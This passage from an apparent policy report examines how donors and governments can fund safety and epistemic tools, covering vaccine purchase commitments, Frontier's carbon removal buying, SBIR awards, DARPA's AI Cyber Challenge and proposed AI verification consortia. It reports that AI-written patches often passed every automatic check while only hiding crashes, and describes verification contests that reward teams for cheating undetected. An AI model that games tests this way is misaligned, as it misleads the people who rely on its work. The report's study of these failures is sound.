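There is little evidence that the commitment achieved its first official objective, speeding up the development of suitable vaccines. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, objects that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that other manufacturers had begun work on theirs before the commitment existed. Kremer and colleagues agree that vaccines covering the strains common in developing countries were already in late-stage trials. GSK's vaccine passed the World Health Organization's checks nine months after the commitment took legal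 effect, so it must already have been near the end of development.

The final evaluation that Gavi published found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on the vaccines then in development. It did find that the commitment had encouraged vials that hold several doses, which made the vaccine cheaper to supply.

The case that the commitment increased supply is stronger. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with a rotavirus vaccine that Gavi bought over a similar period without a special fund. In Gavi's countries, pneumococcal coverage caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. They estimate that if pneumococcal coverage had caught up only as fast as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunized and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

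The commitment may not account for all of that difference. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, completed in 2015, found that coverage had reached three to four times that of two earlier vaccines at the same stage, but attributed some of this to other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization. The final evaluation suggested that demand might have been high anyway because the disease was so deadly. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual, but argue that the vaccine saves lives so cheaply that even a small chance that the commitment sped up adoption would justify it.

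Supply also fell short in the early years. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed introduction in 23 countries. It says the two companies built only enough capacity to meet their contracts, which relied on demand forecasts that proved too low. The final evaluation, which looked at the whole period, judged the forecasts too optimistic and thought they had made manufacturers less confident. The size of a commitment depends on a guess about how much buyers will want, so an error in either direction hurts it.

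Critics also thought the price was too high. MSF argues that Gavi's negotiators knew too little about the manufacturers' costs. Both companies went on selling as the capped price fell to about $3. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of them would probably have accepted less from the start, but argue that offering too little was the bigger risk. They estimate that each dose saved about 0.063 years of healthy life. Paying $2 instead of $3.50 would have freed $1.50 a dose, enough to save about 0.0009 years through another highly cost-effective health programme. On these figures, the lower offer made sense only if the chance of the manufacturers refusing it was below about 1.5%. If the other programme could save a year of healthy life for $150, that threshold would rise to about 25%.

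That defence depends on an estimate of how much good a dose does. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a forecast, so a donor can't tell whether a generous price for a forecasting service would be worth the risk of overpaying.

GSK and Pfizer were the only suppliers until December 2019, when the Serum Institute of India qualified with a vaccine it reportedly planned to sell at $2 a dose. By then the two companies had secured 82% of the fund. Serum received $75 million. Two days after it signed its contract, the donors moved the remaining money to Covid-19 vaccines, as Usher reported in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (2020).

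The pneumococcal commitment's best-supported achievement was extra factory capacity, which matters less for software because a finished program costs little to copy. The closest software equivalent to a vaccine factory is computing power, which matters for tools that are expensive to run. A commitment to buy software would mostly have to encourage invention, and the pneumococcal case provides almost no evidence on that. Finkelstein's study of vaccine policies is better evidence that companies respond to expected sales, although the response she found was mostly in late-stage work.

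### Covid-19 vaccines and carbon removal

In 2020, the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, or $20 a dose, if regulators authorized it. The promise resembled an advance market commitment in that Pfizer bore the cost of failure. But the vaccine had plenty of rich customers, and the government mainly wanted it quickly. The government also paid other companies, such as Moderna, for trials before anyone knew whether their vaccines would work. The speed of the whole effort is therefore weak evidence of what purchase promises achieve by themselves.

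COVAX, an international programme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, set up an advance market commitment for 92 lower-income countries in June 2020. A year later, donors had pledged $9.6 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Summit Raises US $2.4 Billion More For COVAX Global Vaccine Facility*. Devex's *Gavi COVAX AMC summit raises $2.4B, sees new vaccine dose pledges* reported that Gavi expected to secure 1.8 billion doses for delivery in 2021 and early 2022. When COVAX shipped its billionth dose worldwide in January 2022, only about 870 million had gone to the 92 countries, according to Gavi's *Break COVID Now*. Richer countries had ordered earlier, and India had restricted exports from COVAX's main supplier. When many buyers want the same scarce product, those who commit later wait longer, even if they have the money.

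Frontier, which the payments company Stripe launched with other firms in 2022, is a closer precedent for a tool like the public reliability record. It buys carbon removal from suppliers that take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently. Few companies would buy this for their own benefit, because everyone shares the gain. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) puts the total commitment at $1.8 billion.

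By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had contracted for 1,835,427 tons for $679 million, or about $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, 5% of the total, according to Frontier's *Progress*. More than two thirds of those deliveries had come since November 2025. The share is low partly because many contracts have years to run. For example, Frontier (2025) announced one that pays a Canadian company $44.2 million for 122,000 tons between 2026 and 2030. But Frontier warns that some tons may never be delivered.

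| Commitment | Money | What buyers planned or contracted | What suppliers provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal vaccines | $1.5bn in subsidies, of which about $1.3bn went to manufacturers | 1.65bn doses through 2027, as of the end of 2019 | About 1.16bn doses ordered, 2010–2020 |
| COVAX, for 92 countries | $9.6bn pledged by June 2021 | 1.8bn doses for 2021 and early 2022 | About 870m doses by January 2022 |
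| Frontier | $1.8bn committed, $679m contracted | 1.84m tons | 91,837 tons by October 2026 |

Frontier has examined more than 500 companies and negotiates a price with each one it picks, whereas Gavi offered every qualified manufacturer the same terms. Frontier pays larger suppliers only when they deliver but can pay smaller, younger ones up front, according to Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal*. Payment on delivery accounted for $254 million of the $264 million that Frontier's buyers contracted in 2025, according to Frontier's *Annual update 2025*.

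Frontier reports that the carbon removal industry has grown from about a dozen companies in 2022 to hundreds, and that more than 350 other corporate buyers have joined the market. Frontier is itself a buyer, however, and governments also began supporting the industry in those years. Its experience with measurement may be more useful to funders of epistemic tools. In 2022, no independent registry or protocol existed for checking permanent carbon removal, but registries have since verified deliveries by every major method. Buyers thus didn't need a finished measuring system to start, but they did know they wanted tons of carbon dioxide removed.

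Someone also has to take over the payments when an advance market commitment ends. Frontier thinks the carbon removal industry would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly from government policy. With its new money, it will favour projects that governments are likely to support by the time its contracts end.

### A forecasting service for 200 agencies

In an invented example, a forecasting service would cost $6 million to build, and 200 government agencies would each pay $10,000 for it. The builder would bring in $2 million, for a loss of $4 million, so nobody builds it. A group of donors then promises to add $40,000 to each of the first 200 sales. The builder can now bring in $10 million, for a profit of $4 million, and the donors spend $8 million if the service succeeds and nothing if it fails.

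The subsidy also protects the builder from hold-up. If the agencies bargained together and pushed the price they pay down to almost nothing, the builder would still collect about $8 million from the donors.

A subsidy of $20,000 a sale would cover the $6 million if success were certain. The larger subsidy compensates for the risk of failure. A builder with a 60% chance of success would earn $6 million on average and just break even, and one with worse odds would stay away.

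Grants could be much cheaper if donors knew each builder's chance of success. A builder with a 90% chance expects $1.8 million from the agencies, so a $4.2 million grant would cover the rest of its costs, and donors would pay about $4.7 million on average for each working service. A builder with a 30% chance would need $5.4 million, which raises the donors' cost to $18 million per working service. The commitment costs donors $8 million per working service in either case and attracts only builders who think their chances are good. It is therefore the better choice when donors can't tell strong teams from weak ones, but grants to strong teams cost less when they can.

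This calculation also leaves out the difficulty of raising $6 million before the tool earns anything, which is easier for a large company than for a nonprofit team. Frontier's advance payments address this problem, and the Serum Institute received substantial push funding for its vaccine. Kremer and colleagues see commitments as a supplement to direct research funding, not a replacement for it.

Competition can also turn the builder's profit into a loss. If two builders succeed and each makes 100 sales, each takes in $5 million but loses $1 million overall. A cautious company would consider this before starting. Kremer and Glennerster originally proposed concentrating the reward on one supplier, whereas Gavi reserved some money for later entrants, hoping to lower prices. Kremer and colleagues warn that for products far from the market, rewarding a series of entrants weakens the incentive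 to be first and may raise the cost substantially.

Cheating is also easier with software than with vaccines, because a vaccine manufacturer has to make and deliver real doses. The builder could pay an agency $15,000 to sign up for a service its staff will never use. The agency would be $5,000 better off after paying its $10,000 share, and the builder would keep $35,000. Donors to the forecasting service would need to check that agencies use it, and perhaps to pay in stages as agencies renew.

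### Writing the specification

The calculation assumes that someone can tell whether the forecasting service works. A specification might require the service to answer 1,000 questions about events in the following year, which an independent panel would write after the builder hands over the software. The average squared error of its forecasts would have to be at least 10% lower than that of the best existing forecasts, for example 0.135 instead of 0.150.

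This would be a good test of ordinary forecasting, but it would give the builder almost no reason to forecast catastrophes well. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 questions concern disasters that each have a 1% chance of happening. A service that always answers 0% to those ten adds an expected 0.0001 to its squared error on each. This raises its average error across all the questions by one millionth, compared with the 0.015 improvement that it needs to pass. A logarithmic score would heavily penalize the service for ruling out a disaster that then happened, but there is about a 90% chance that none of the ten would happen that year, in which case the service would not be penalized.

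The panel could instead ask about longer periods, which would give more of the warning signs time to appear, but the builder would then wait longer to be paid. If investors expect 10% a year, a $10 million payment due in five years is worth about $6.2 million today, barely more than the cost of building the service. If the payment is due in six years, it is worth about $5.6 million today, which is less than that cost.

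General AI assistants may also improve enough in two years to meet a standard that looks demanding now, in which case the donors would owe $8 million for something the agencies could get elsewhere. The specification could require the service to beat the best cheap alternative available on the day of the test, but the builder would then want a larger subsidy for the risk that general models catch up.

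A deliberation tool is harder to specify because people disagree about what a good discussion produces. The simplest measure would be how much agreement participants reach. Suppose one tool finds that 90% of a town's residents agree that "everyone should have a decent home", while another finds that 62% support building 400 flats beside the station. A rule requiring 80% agreement would reward the first tool for a platitude and reject the second, whose result the council could act on.

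Participation, satisfaction and adoption have similar problems as measures. A builder can pay people to take part, and participants may be most satisfied with a tool that flatters them. Whether a council adopts the recommendations depends on its politics as much as on the tool. A more promising measure is whether participants can describe their opponents' views more accurately afterward, which assessors could check against what the opponents say they believe. Assessors could also run the same consultation with two random groups and see whether they reach similar conclusions. A tool could do well on both measures and still not affect any decision.

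Donors could ask a panel of experts to decide case by case whether a tool had helped. That would avoid rewarding platitudes but weaken the protection against hold-up. A builder who can't predict what the panel will accept has to allow for a refusal after spending the money, much as a vaccine company has to allow for a low price.

A treaty-verification tool seems easier to test, at least against violations that assessors can think of. They could set up a mock data centre, hide violations in it and count how many the tool finds. If they hid 60 and the tool found them all, they could be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 5% of violations like those. But a government that intended to cheat would study the tool and look for a kind of violation the assessors had not thought of. Real use wouldn't show whether the tool catches such violations either, because we would expect inspections to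 find nothing both when a treaty is working and when the other side is cheating successfully.

The market test also fails for a tool built for one treaty. The forecasting service has 200 possible buyers, but this tool may have two, and each will want it only if the other accepts it and the treaty exists. If the tool costs $50 million and there is a 20% chance that the governments will sign, the donors would have to promise at least $250 million, payable on signing. They could offer less for passing the mock inspection, whether or not anyone adopted the tool. That would be a prize, and the donors might pay for a tool that neither government trusted.

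Parts of these tools may be easier to specify than the complete tools. A commitment could cover a seal that shows when someone has opened a computer chip's casing, or better software for computing on encrypted data. Banks might buy such products too, which would test market demand for them.

### Proposals and prizes for AI

Detailed proposals for an advance market commitment for AI safety or epistemic tools are hard to find. Kremer and colleagues suggested extending the approach from health to agricultural and sustainability problems in developing countries. PECC, a Pacific policy network of business people, officials and academics, has called for "market-shaping policies" to help AI auditing and oversight tools mature, which could mean anything from tax credits to guaranteed purchases. PECC also cites an estimate that the sector could be worth $276 billion by 2030. If that is roughly right,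 many of these tools will find customers without a commitment.

Prizes are more common than advance market commitments. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, offered $250,000 for new AI safety benchmarks in its SafeBench competition. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a much larger contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025 with a first prize of $4 million. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source programs.

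The organizers of the DARPA contest could judge the results because they had planted flaws in the code and knew where they were. Assessors could run a similar test on a tool that looks for errors in scientific papers, like one of the winners at the 2025 hackathon. They would insert mistakes into sound papers, then count how many the tool found and how many false alarms it raised. This would work for miscopied figures and faulty statistics, but less well for experimental design, where experts may disagree about whether something is a mistake.

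## Public procurement and purchases required by law

A government can create demand for a protective tool in three ways. It can buy a finished tool for its own use, pay for the development of a tool it may later buy, or pass a law that requires others to buy one.

Buying a finished tool, funding its development and requiring others by law to buy it differ in who pays and who loses money if the tool fails. Suppose a forecasting service costs $6 million to build. If agencies buy only the finished service, the builder carries the whole risk. Under a development contract, the agency pays before it knows whether the service will work. If a law required 1,000 banks to subscribe at $10,000 a year, the builder would again carry the risk, but it could expect $10 million a year without public spending.

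Government purchases of finished tools do little to get new ones built, unless an agency commits in advance to buy them (an advance market commitment). The best evidence on how governments can get new tools built concerns development funding.

### Small awards for early research

The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme requires 11 American federal agencies to spend 3.2% of their outside research budgets on small companies. In 2013, a company could win up to $150,000 for nine months of work to show that its idea was feasible (Phase 1). Winners could then apply for up to $1 million over two years (Phase 2).

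Companies that win awards may be better than those that lose, so simply comparing the two groups could exaggerate what the money achieves. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) avoids this problem by comparing companies ranked just above and just below the cutoff in Department of Energy competitions. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many awards there would be. On average, 11 companies applied and one or two won. Companies close to the cutoff are much alike, so a later difference between those that won and those that lost probably comes from the award.

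A Phase 1 award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier draft, reported a rise from 10% to 19%. Howell thinks the effect is unlikely to come from investors treating the award as a sign of quality. The effect was stronger for companies that were short of money.

Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, followed more than 4,500 applicants from 1995 to 2013. Winners of Phase 1 awards, worth $150,000, had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would otherwise have had. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by about 250% from an average of 12, a gain of about 30. Phase 2 awards, worth $1 million, roughly doubled the same measure from an average of 20 but had no detectable effect on jobs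 or revenue. Phase 1 therefore added about ten times as many weighted patents per dollar. The Phase 2 estimate is also less reliable and probably too high.

Some of the best companies never applied for the larger Phase 2 award. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that almost 40% of Phase 1 winners did not apply, and that those with venture investors were especially likely not to. The rules excluded companies that were majority-owned by investors and companies that had changed their business strategy. An agency could make the same mistake with AI tools, whose makers often have to change their plans when a new model comes out.

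The Department of Energy did not buy what the companies it funded made, so its awards were push funding. The Department of Defense can follow a research award with a contract to supply the armed forces.

### Who should choose the topic

The Air Force traditionally announced narrow topics for its small-business awards, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018, it added Open competitions, where companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches. Rathje worked for the Air Force.

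Three evaluators scored each proposal separately, and the budget determined the cutoff score for winning. The study again compared companies on either side of the cutoff, mainly using 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before. The table shows the effect of winning an Open award. Its averages are calculated from ratios in the study.

| What the company did by early 2023 | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an Open award |
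|---|---|---|
| Won a military contract outside the SBIR programme | 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Raised venture capital | 7% | +12 points |
| Obtained a patent | 11% | +8.9 points |
| Obtained a patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | 4% | +7 points |

Winning a Conventional award, for which the Air Force specified the topic, had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, even though it paid about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for an Open award. It did make the company more likely to win further SBIR awards, and officials had long complained of "SBIR mills" that depend on research awards and sell little.

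Open competitions attracted younger companies with less defence experience, so part of the difference could come from who applied. But Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to Conventional competitions. Winning a Conventional competition did increase patenting when the topic was more loosely worded.

Suppose an agency has $1.5 million for first awards. It could make 30 Open awards, which would lead to military contracts for about 3.4 additional companies, or roughly $440,000 per additional company. It could instead make ten Conventional awards, which on these estimates would add none. The calculation assumes that the effect near the cutoff holds for every winner. A company's later contract may also cover a different technology from its award.

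An agency that doesn't know which tool it needs should probably describe its problem, make many small awards and keep most of its budget for buying what works. For example, a foreign ministry that wants earlier warning of crises might invite proposals for any method that provides it, rather than only for software that summarizes embassy cables.

This advice may not suit an agency without money for later purchases, because Howell and colleagues think that Open awards work partly by letting winners show investors that a large customer is interested. The effects were also larger for companies outside the defence industry, which could adapt something they were already developing for private customers. A forecasting company could do the same, because banks buy forecasts. A company making a treaty inspector probably couldn't, and only governments know what they would agree to let it inspect, so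 a narrower specification may be unavoidable there. Venture capital is also a poor measure of success for a tool whose benefits investors can't turn into profit.

### What DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge produced

The AI Cyber Challenge had a narrow specification. Entrants' systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025, where each received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model use for about 143 hours of work.

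DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws, so some accounts give lower success rates. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them.

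DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average cost of about $152 per task. It counts each success as a task, whether that is proof of a flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on a security alert, or a set of linked findings. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, which implies about 2,360 successes. Many of these must concern the same flaws, since there were only 72 distinct ones. The spending comes to about $5,000 per distinct flaw, which is still cheap for a serious flaw in widely used software. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems or the $30.5 million set aside for prizes over the whole competition.

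In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), some of whom were members of competing teams, studied the systems' code and the contest's records. They attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. One very large program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed at least two leading systems, while the winner kept working to the end. Many of the planted flaws were also not very hard to find. In laboratory tests, a standard technique that runs a program on many altered inputs found 34 of the 63.

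For a government buyer, the most useful result from Zhang and colleagues is that AI-written patches can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. They gave software flaws to two simple AI agents, and many of the resulting patches passed. Experts found that 38% of one agent's passing patches and 46% of the other's were wrong, often because they hid the crash without fixing the underlying fault. A buyer who paid for every patch that passed the tests would have paid for those too. Expert checking took about one person-week per agent, which is practical in a contest but would become the main cost if agencies bought thousands of patches.

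DARPA dealt with the free-rider problem by making public release a condition of taking part. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, finalists had to publish their code and could get help with selling products based on it. But in March 2026, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues) reported that all seven finalists' systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that built them. It proposes a common framework for running such systems, and Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, announced that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, had taken it on.

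DARPA also offered $1.4 million in prizes for using the technology on real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. DARPA paid $830,000, or $10,000 a flaw.

Some teams continued their work after the competition. According to Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, the team behind FuzzingBrain has found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of these flaws and patched 36. Team Atlanta, the winner, found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and nine of those flaws have been fixed so far. These counts may overlap with DARPA's.

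Woeste also writes that engineers reproduced all 27 suspected real flaws from the final before reporting anything to the volunteers who maintain the programs. Some were harmless by the projects' own standards, since one project warns users to expect errors when they open a damaged document. Maintainers already receive many worthless AI-written reports, so this paid checking helped make the contest useful to them.

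The contest paid for repairs to open-source code, which venture investors had neglected. It is unclear how much sooner the repairs came as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI now have their own programmes for finding flaws in such code, called Project Glasswing and Daybreak respectively. IFP wants the government to support a larger three-year effort that would give free computing power to the people who defend critical infrastructure.

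### Tools for consulting the public

Governments also need software for hearing from their citizens. In Britain, the government's Incubator for AI, a team inside the civil service, built Consult, which drafts a list of recurring themes in the free-text answers to a public consultation and sorts the answers by theme. Officials check and edit the results.

Consult's first live use, in 2025, was on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew more than 2,000 responses. The team compared Consult's sorting with the officials' and reported an F1 score of 0.76. F1 accounts for both missed themes and wrongly attached ones. If officials and Consult each attached a theme to 100 answers, and 76 of those answers were the same, the score would be 0.76. The team judged that the differences had little effect on which themes were most common.

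The government said that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a later review of the water industry in England and Wales in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking its work. The government estimates that using the tool everywhere would save 75,000 working days a year, worth £20 million.

Consult's builder evaluated its own tool, as Elicit did with its agent. The evaluation can't show whether Consult improves decisions, because the tool was judged successful if its summary matched the one officials would have reached by hand. The Scottish Government later introduced a bill on cosmetic procedures, but its staff would have analysed the consultation responses even without Consult. Decisions might improve if ministries used the time they save to consult more often, or to read the unusual answers that fit no theme.

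Software that makes public comments easier to read also doesn't show who wrote them. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Software that only counted themes would have included the fake comments in its totals.

Taiwan provides better evidence that online deliberation can affect policy. In its 2015 consultation on Uber, officials agreed beforehand that statements with broad support across the opinion groups on Polis would set the agenda for a public meeting with Uber, taxi companies and ministries. One statement, that the government should use the dispute to make taxi companies improve their service, had about 95% support. In 2016, the transport ministry created a new category of taxi that passengers could hail by app and that didn't have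 to be yellow.

The dispute continued after that agreement. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after Taiwan raised the fines for unlicensed transport, returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental companies, and was still fighting new restrictions in 2019. The consultation seems to have shaped some of the rules but not settled who had to follow them.

The volunteers and officials behind this process, called vTaiwan, said in 2018 that it had covered 26 issues and that more than 80% had led to government action. These were their own counts, and "action" can mean many things. Ministries could choose which issues to submit and did not have to follow the results. vTaiwan's influence declined afterward.

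In a larger test in 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and brought about 450 people together in small online groups to discuss fraudulent advertising. The participants favoured making platforms verify who pays for advertisements, and that summer the legislature passed a law requiring this. The public was already angry about online fraud, so the law might have passed without the discussion.

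In both cases a ministry had asked a question and was ready to act on the answer. That readiness probably mattered more than the software, which in the Uber case was free and brought its makers little income. Consult is also free for departments, so a company that tried to sell governments either kind of tool would be competing with free software. Public use of deliberation tools can therefore grow a good deal without creating much of a market.

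### Two plans for AI assurance and verification

The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organization, published Kraprayoon's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* in June 2025. Assurance here means checking that AI systems are reliable. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix failures that drive away customers, such as bad chatbots and crashing cars, but to neglect costly basic research, defences against hostile states, and failures that arise when many companies' AI agents interact, because it is unclear who would be liable for them.

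His main proposal is a consortium under DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. Companies would contribute access to their models and computing power, and in return they would share the costs, see results early and keep full commercial rights to them. He would choose the type of payment based on how mature the technology is, with quick grants for basic questions and guaranteed purchases where someone can define a clear milestone. A fellowship for early-career researchers, including a budget for small grants, would cost about $40 million a year.

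A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a DARPA programme, with NSF and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on understanding and controlling AI systems. This was close to part of Kraprayoon's idea, but the plan did not adopt his consortium.

IFP made a more specific proposal in 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the ability to slow automated AI research through international agreement. Such an agreement would require each side to check how the other uses its AI chips. Possible methods include measuring a data centre's power use to infer the type of work it is doing, repeating a small sample of computations as a spot check, and using AI inspectors that examine secret records, report only whether the agreement has been broken and then have their memory erased. None of these methods is mature, and according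 to IFP barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

IFP argues that verification technologies are too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone. It wants CAISI and industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium that would set goals, give grants, coordinate a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify, and arrange access to hardware. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for experiments might cost tens of millions, which is more than most small teams can afford.

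The proposed prizes address a weakness of mock inspections, which test only the violations that assessors thought of. In IFP's contest, each team would get a small computing cluster and sign pretend agreements about how to use it. Teams could win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. A team with money at stake would look for tricks that assessors had not imagined, though a national intelligence agency would have far more time and staff to find them.

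IFP thinks donors could start the consortium without the government, but it sees three advantages in official involvement: rival companies would be more likely to cooperate, diplomats could explain which limits they might negotiate, and everyone would have more reason to believe that someone will use the results. The third advantage affects demand, because developers have little reason to build inspection tools for a treaty that no government seems to want.

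The consortium is still only a recommendation. More than a year after Kraprayoon's memo, IFP was still urging DARPA and NSF to start verification programmes. Neither the consortium plan nor IFP's proposal includes money for forecasting, fact-checking or deliberation. Security and verification may have gained advocates sooner because agencies can say how they would use the results.

### Customers created by law

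Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. A legal duty of this kind can create demand for tools that companies would not buy voluntarily. The British Post Office had no wish to pay for software that compared its public statements with its internal records, but an auditor with a legal mandate could have needed it.

The market for audit software would be small at first. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, applies its heaviest duties to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. Suppose an audit requirement with similar coverage applied to 15 companies, and each paid $3 million a year for an audit. Auditors would earn $45 million a year, and if they spent a fifth of it on software, toolmakers would earn $9 million. That could support a few specialist companies, but it is less than 0.1% of what cybersecurity companies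 raised from investors in 2025.

Auditors would mostly buy tools that produce evidence about a particular company, such as automated tests of a model's behaviour, records of who has had access to its weights, and software that searches internal documents for broken promises. Tests of how often a model flatters its users could also sell if the audit rules cover flattery. But if an audit only compares a company's conduct with its own written safety plan, products that organize paperwork may sell best.

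Laws that require companies to make certain purchases favour tools that one identifiable company can install and an inspector can check. Such laws would not create demand for the public reliability record or for a forecast about the whole world, because neither would help a company meet a legal duty.

Two of IFP's other recommendations would place duties on a small number of manufacturers. IFP wants Congress to require companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. It also wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require AI chips to verify their location. Mandatory screening might still bring toolmakers little money, since the screening tools SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism are free. Free screening would be good for safety, but someone would have to keep paying the nonprofits that maintain these tools.

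Companies that must buy an audit often prefer a lenient one. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories required to get pollution audits normally chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to a random half of the factories in the study, paid the auditors from a central fund and had a sample of readings checked again. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

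The result suggests that Illinois would get more honest audits, and stronger demand for accurate tools, if developers did not choose their auditors. The experiment would be hard to repeat with fifteen large AI companies, though, because few auditors understand frontier models and some may also want other contracts from the same companies.

A vague legal duty can also lead to hardly any purchases. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) found published audits for only 18 of the 391 employers they checked. Employers could decide for themselves whether their software fell under the law, so those without a published audit were not necessarily breaking it.

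AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law, and would let people report misconduct through the agency's website. The register would help developers find auditors and help the state remove dishonest ones. But being listed would be little evidence that an auditor can judge a model well, so Akerlof's problem would remain until someone checked the audits.

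Toolmakers have to decide well before 2028 whether to prepare for the Illinois audits. The vaccine companies Finkelstein studied invested because they believed that officials would keep their policies in place. State AI rules are less secure, since Congress could override them. An investor who sees a 50% chance of that will value the expected sales at about half what they would be worth if the rules were certain to stay.

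### Objections to relying on governments

Government purchasing is slow. DARPA announced its cyber contest in 2023 and held the final two years later. IFP estimates that AI's abilities in cyber operations double roughly every five months. At that rate, they would double almost five times in two years, and a specification written at the start would be badly out of date by the end. DARPA adapted by holding unscored practice rounds and changing the rules between the semifinal and the final.

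Some procurement methods are faster. Air Force Open awards lasted three months, and Kraprayoon proposes flexible contracts that avoid many of the usual procurement rules. But Howell reports that an SBIR application can occupy one or two employees for two months, which is a lot for a three-person team. An agency that buys faster also has less time to check what it is buying, and might end up with something like the patches that passed every automatic test but were wrong.

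Governments also tend to keep paying the same companies. Howell and colleagues found that about 75% of the Defense Department's SBIR winners in 2019 had also won in the previous three years, compared with about 50% at the Department of Energy. In the energy programme, each previous award reduced the effect of a new one on patents by about 20%. Research money for AI tools could likewise go mostly to a few experienced bidders. An agency could reserve some awards for newcomers and stop paying companies that never find a user.

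The verification consortium has a related problem, because the companies whose computing it would inspect would help set its goals. They know the hardware and would have to install the tools, so excluding them would be impractical. But they might steer the work toward limits that burden them little. IFP's contest would help only if people outside those companies could enter it and see the results.

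The hardest objection to public procurement concerns tools that judge what is true. Governments already pay for statistics, weather forecasts and public auditors, and few people mind. But a tool that rates politicians' claims would have to rate the government's own, and ministers could cut its budget or choose its managers. In 2022, the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Critics called it a ministry of truth, and the department suspended it after three weeks, before it had done any work.

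A government can support accurate information without issuing verdicts on what is true. It could pay for reliably dated news archives, which past-casting needs, or for collections of settled forecasting questions that anyone can use to test a model. It could also publish its own predictions of each policy's cost and effects in a form that outsiders can score later. To issue verdicts, it would need an institution that it can't easily punish. Laws and reputations built over decades give national statistics offices some protection, but a new fact-checking office would not have that kind of reputation by its first election.

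## Nonprofit builders and the argument for companies

A nonprofit builder is an organization that develops and runs a tool itself and has no owners to pay. It seems well suited to a tool that rates politicians' claims, because no minister or shareholder can order it to change a rating. But it still needs money, and someone has to maintain the tool after the first donors stop giving.

Nonprofit builders take several forms. A standing nonprofit runs a service for as long as people support it. A focused research organization (FRO) is a team that works on one technical goal for a few years, then closes or becomes something else. An incubator pays people to start projects in the hope that some will grow into organizations of their own.

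### A free service for 762 million websites

A website certificate is a small file that lets a visitor's browser confirm that it has reached the real site and set up an encrypted connection. Companies used to charge for certificates, and many small sites did without them. Since 2015, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), an American nonprofit, has issued them free through Let's Encrypt. Software on the website's server requests the certificate, proves that it controls the address and renews the certificate before it expires, so ISRG staff don't have to handle the request.

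ISRG (2025) reports that the number of websites using Let's Encrypt grew from 492 million to 762 million in a year. When the service began, 39% of page loads on the internet were encrypted, and in many parts of the world the figure is now above 95%. ISRG claims only part of the credit. Browser makers also pushed websites to encrypt, and in 2018 Google's Chrome began labelling every unencrypted site "Not secure".

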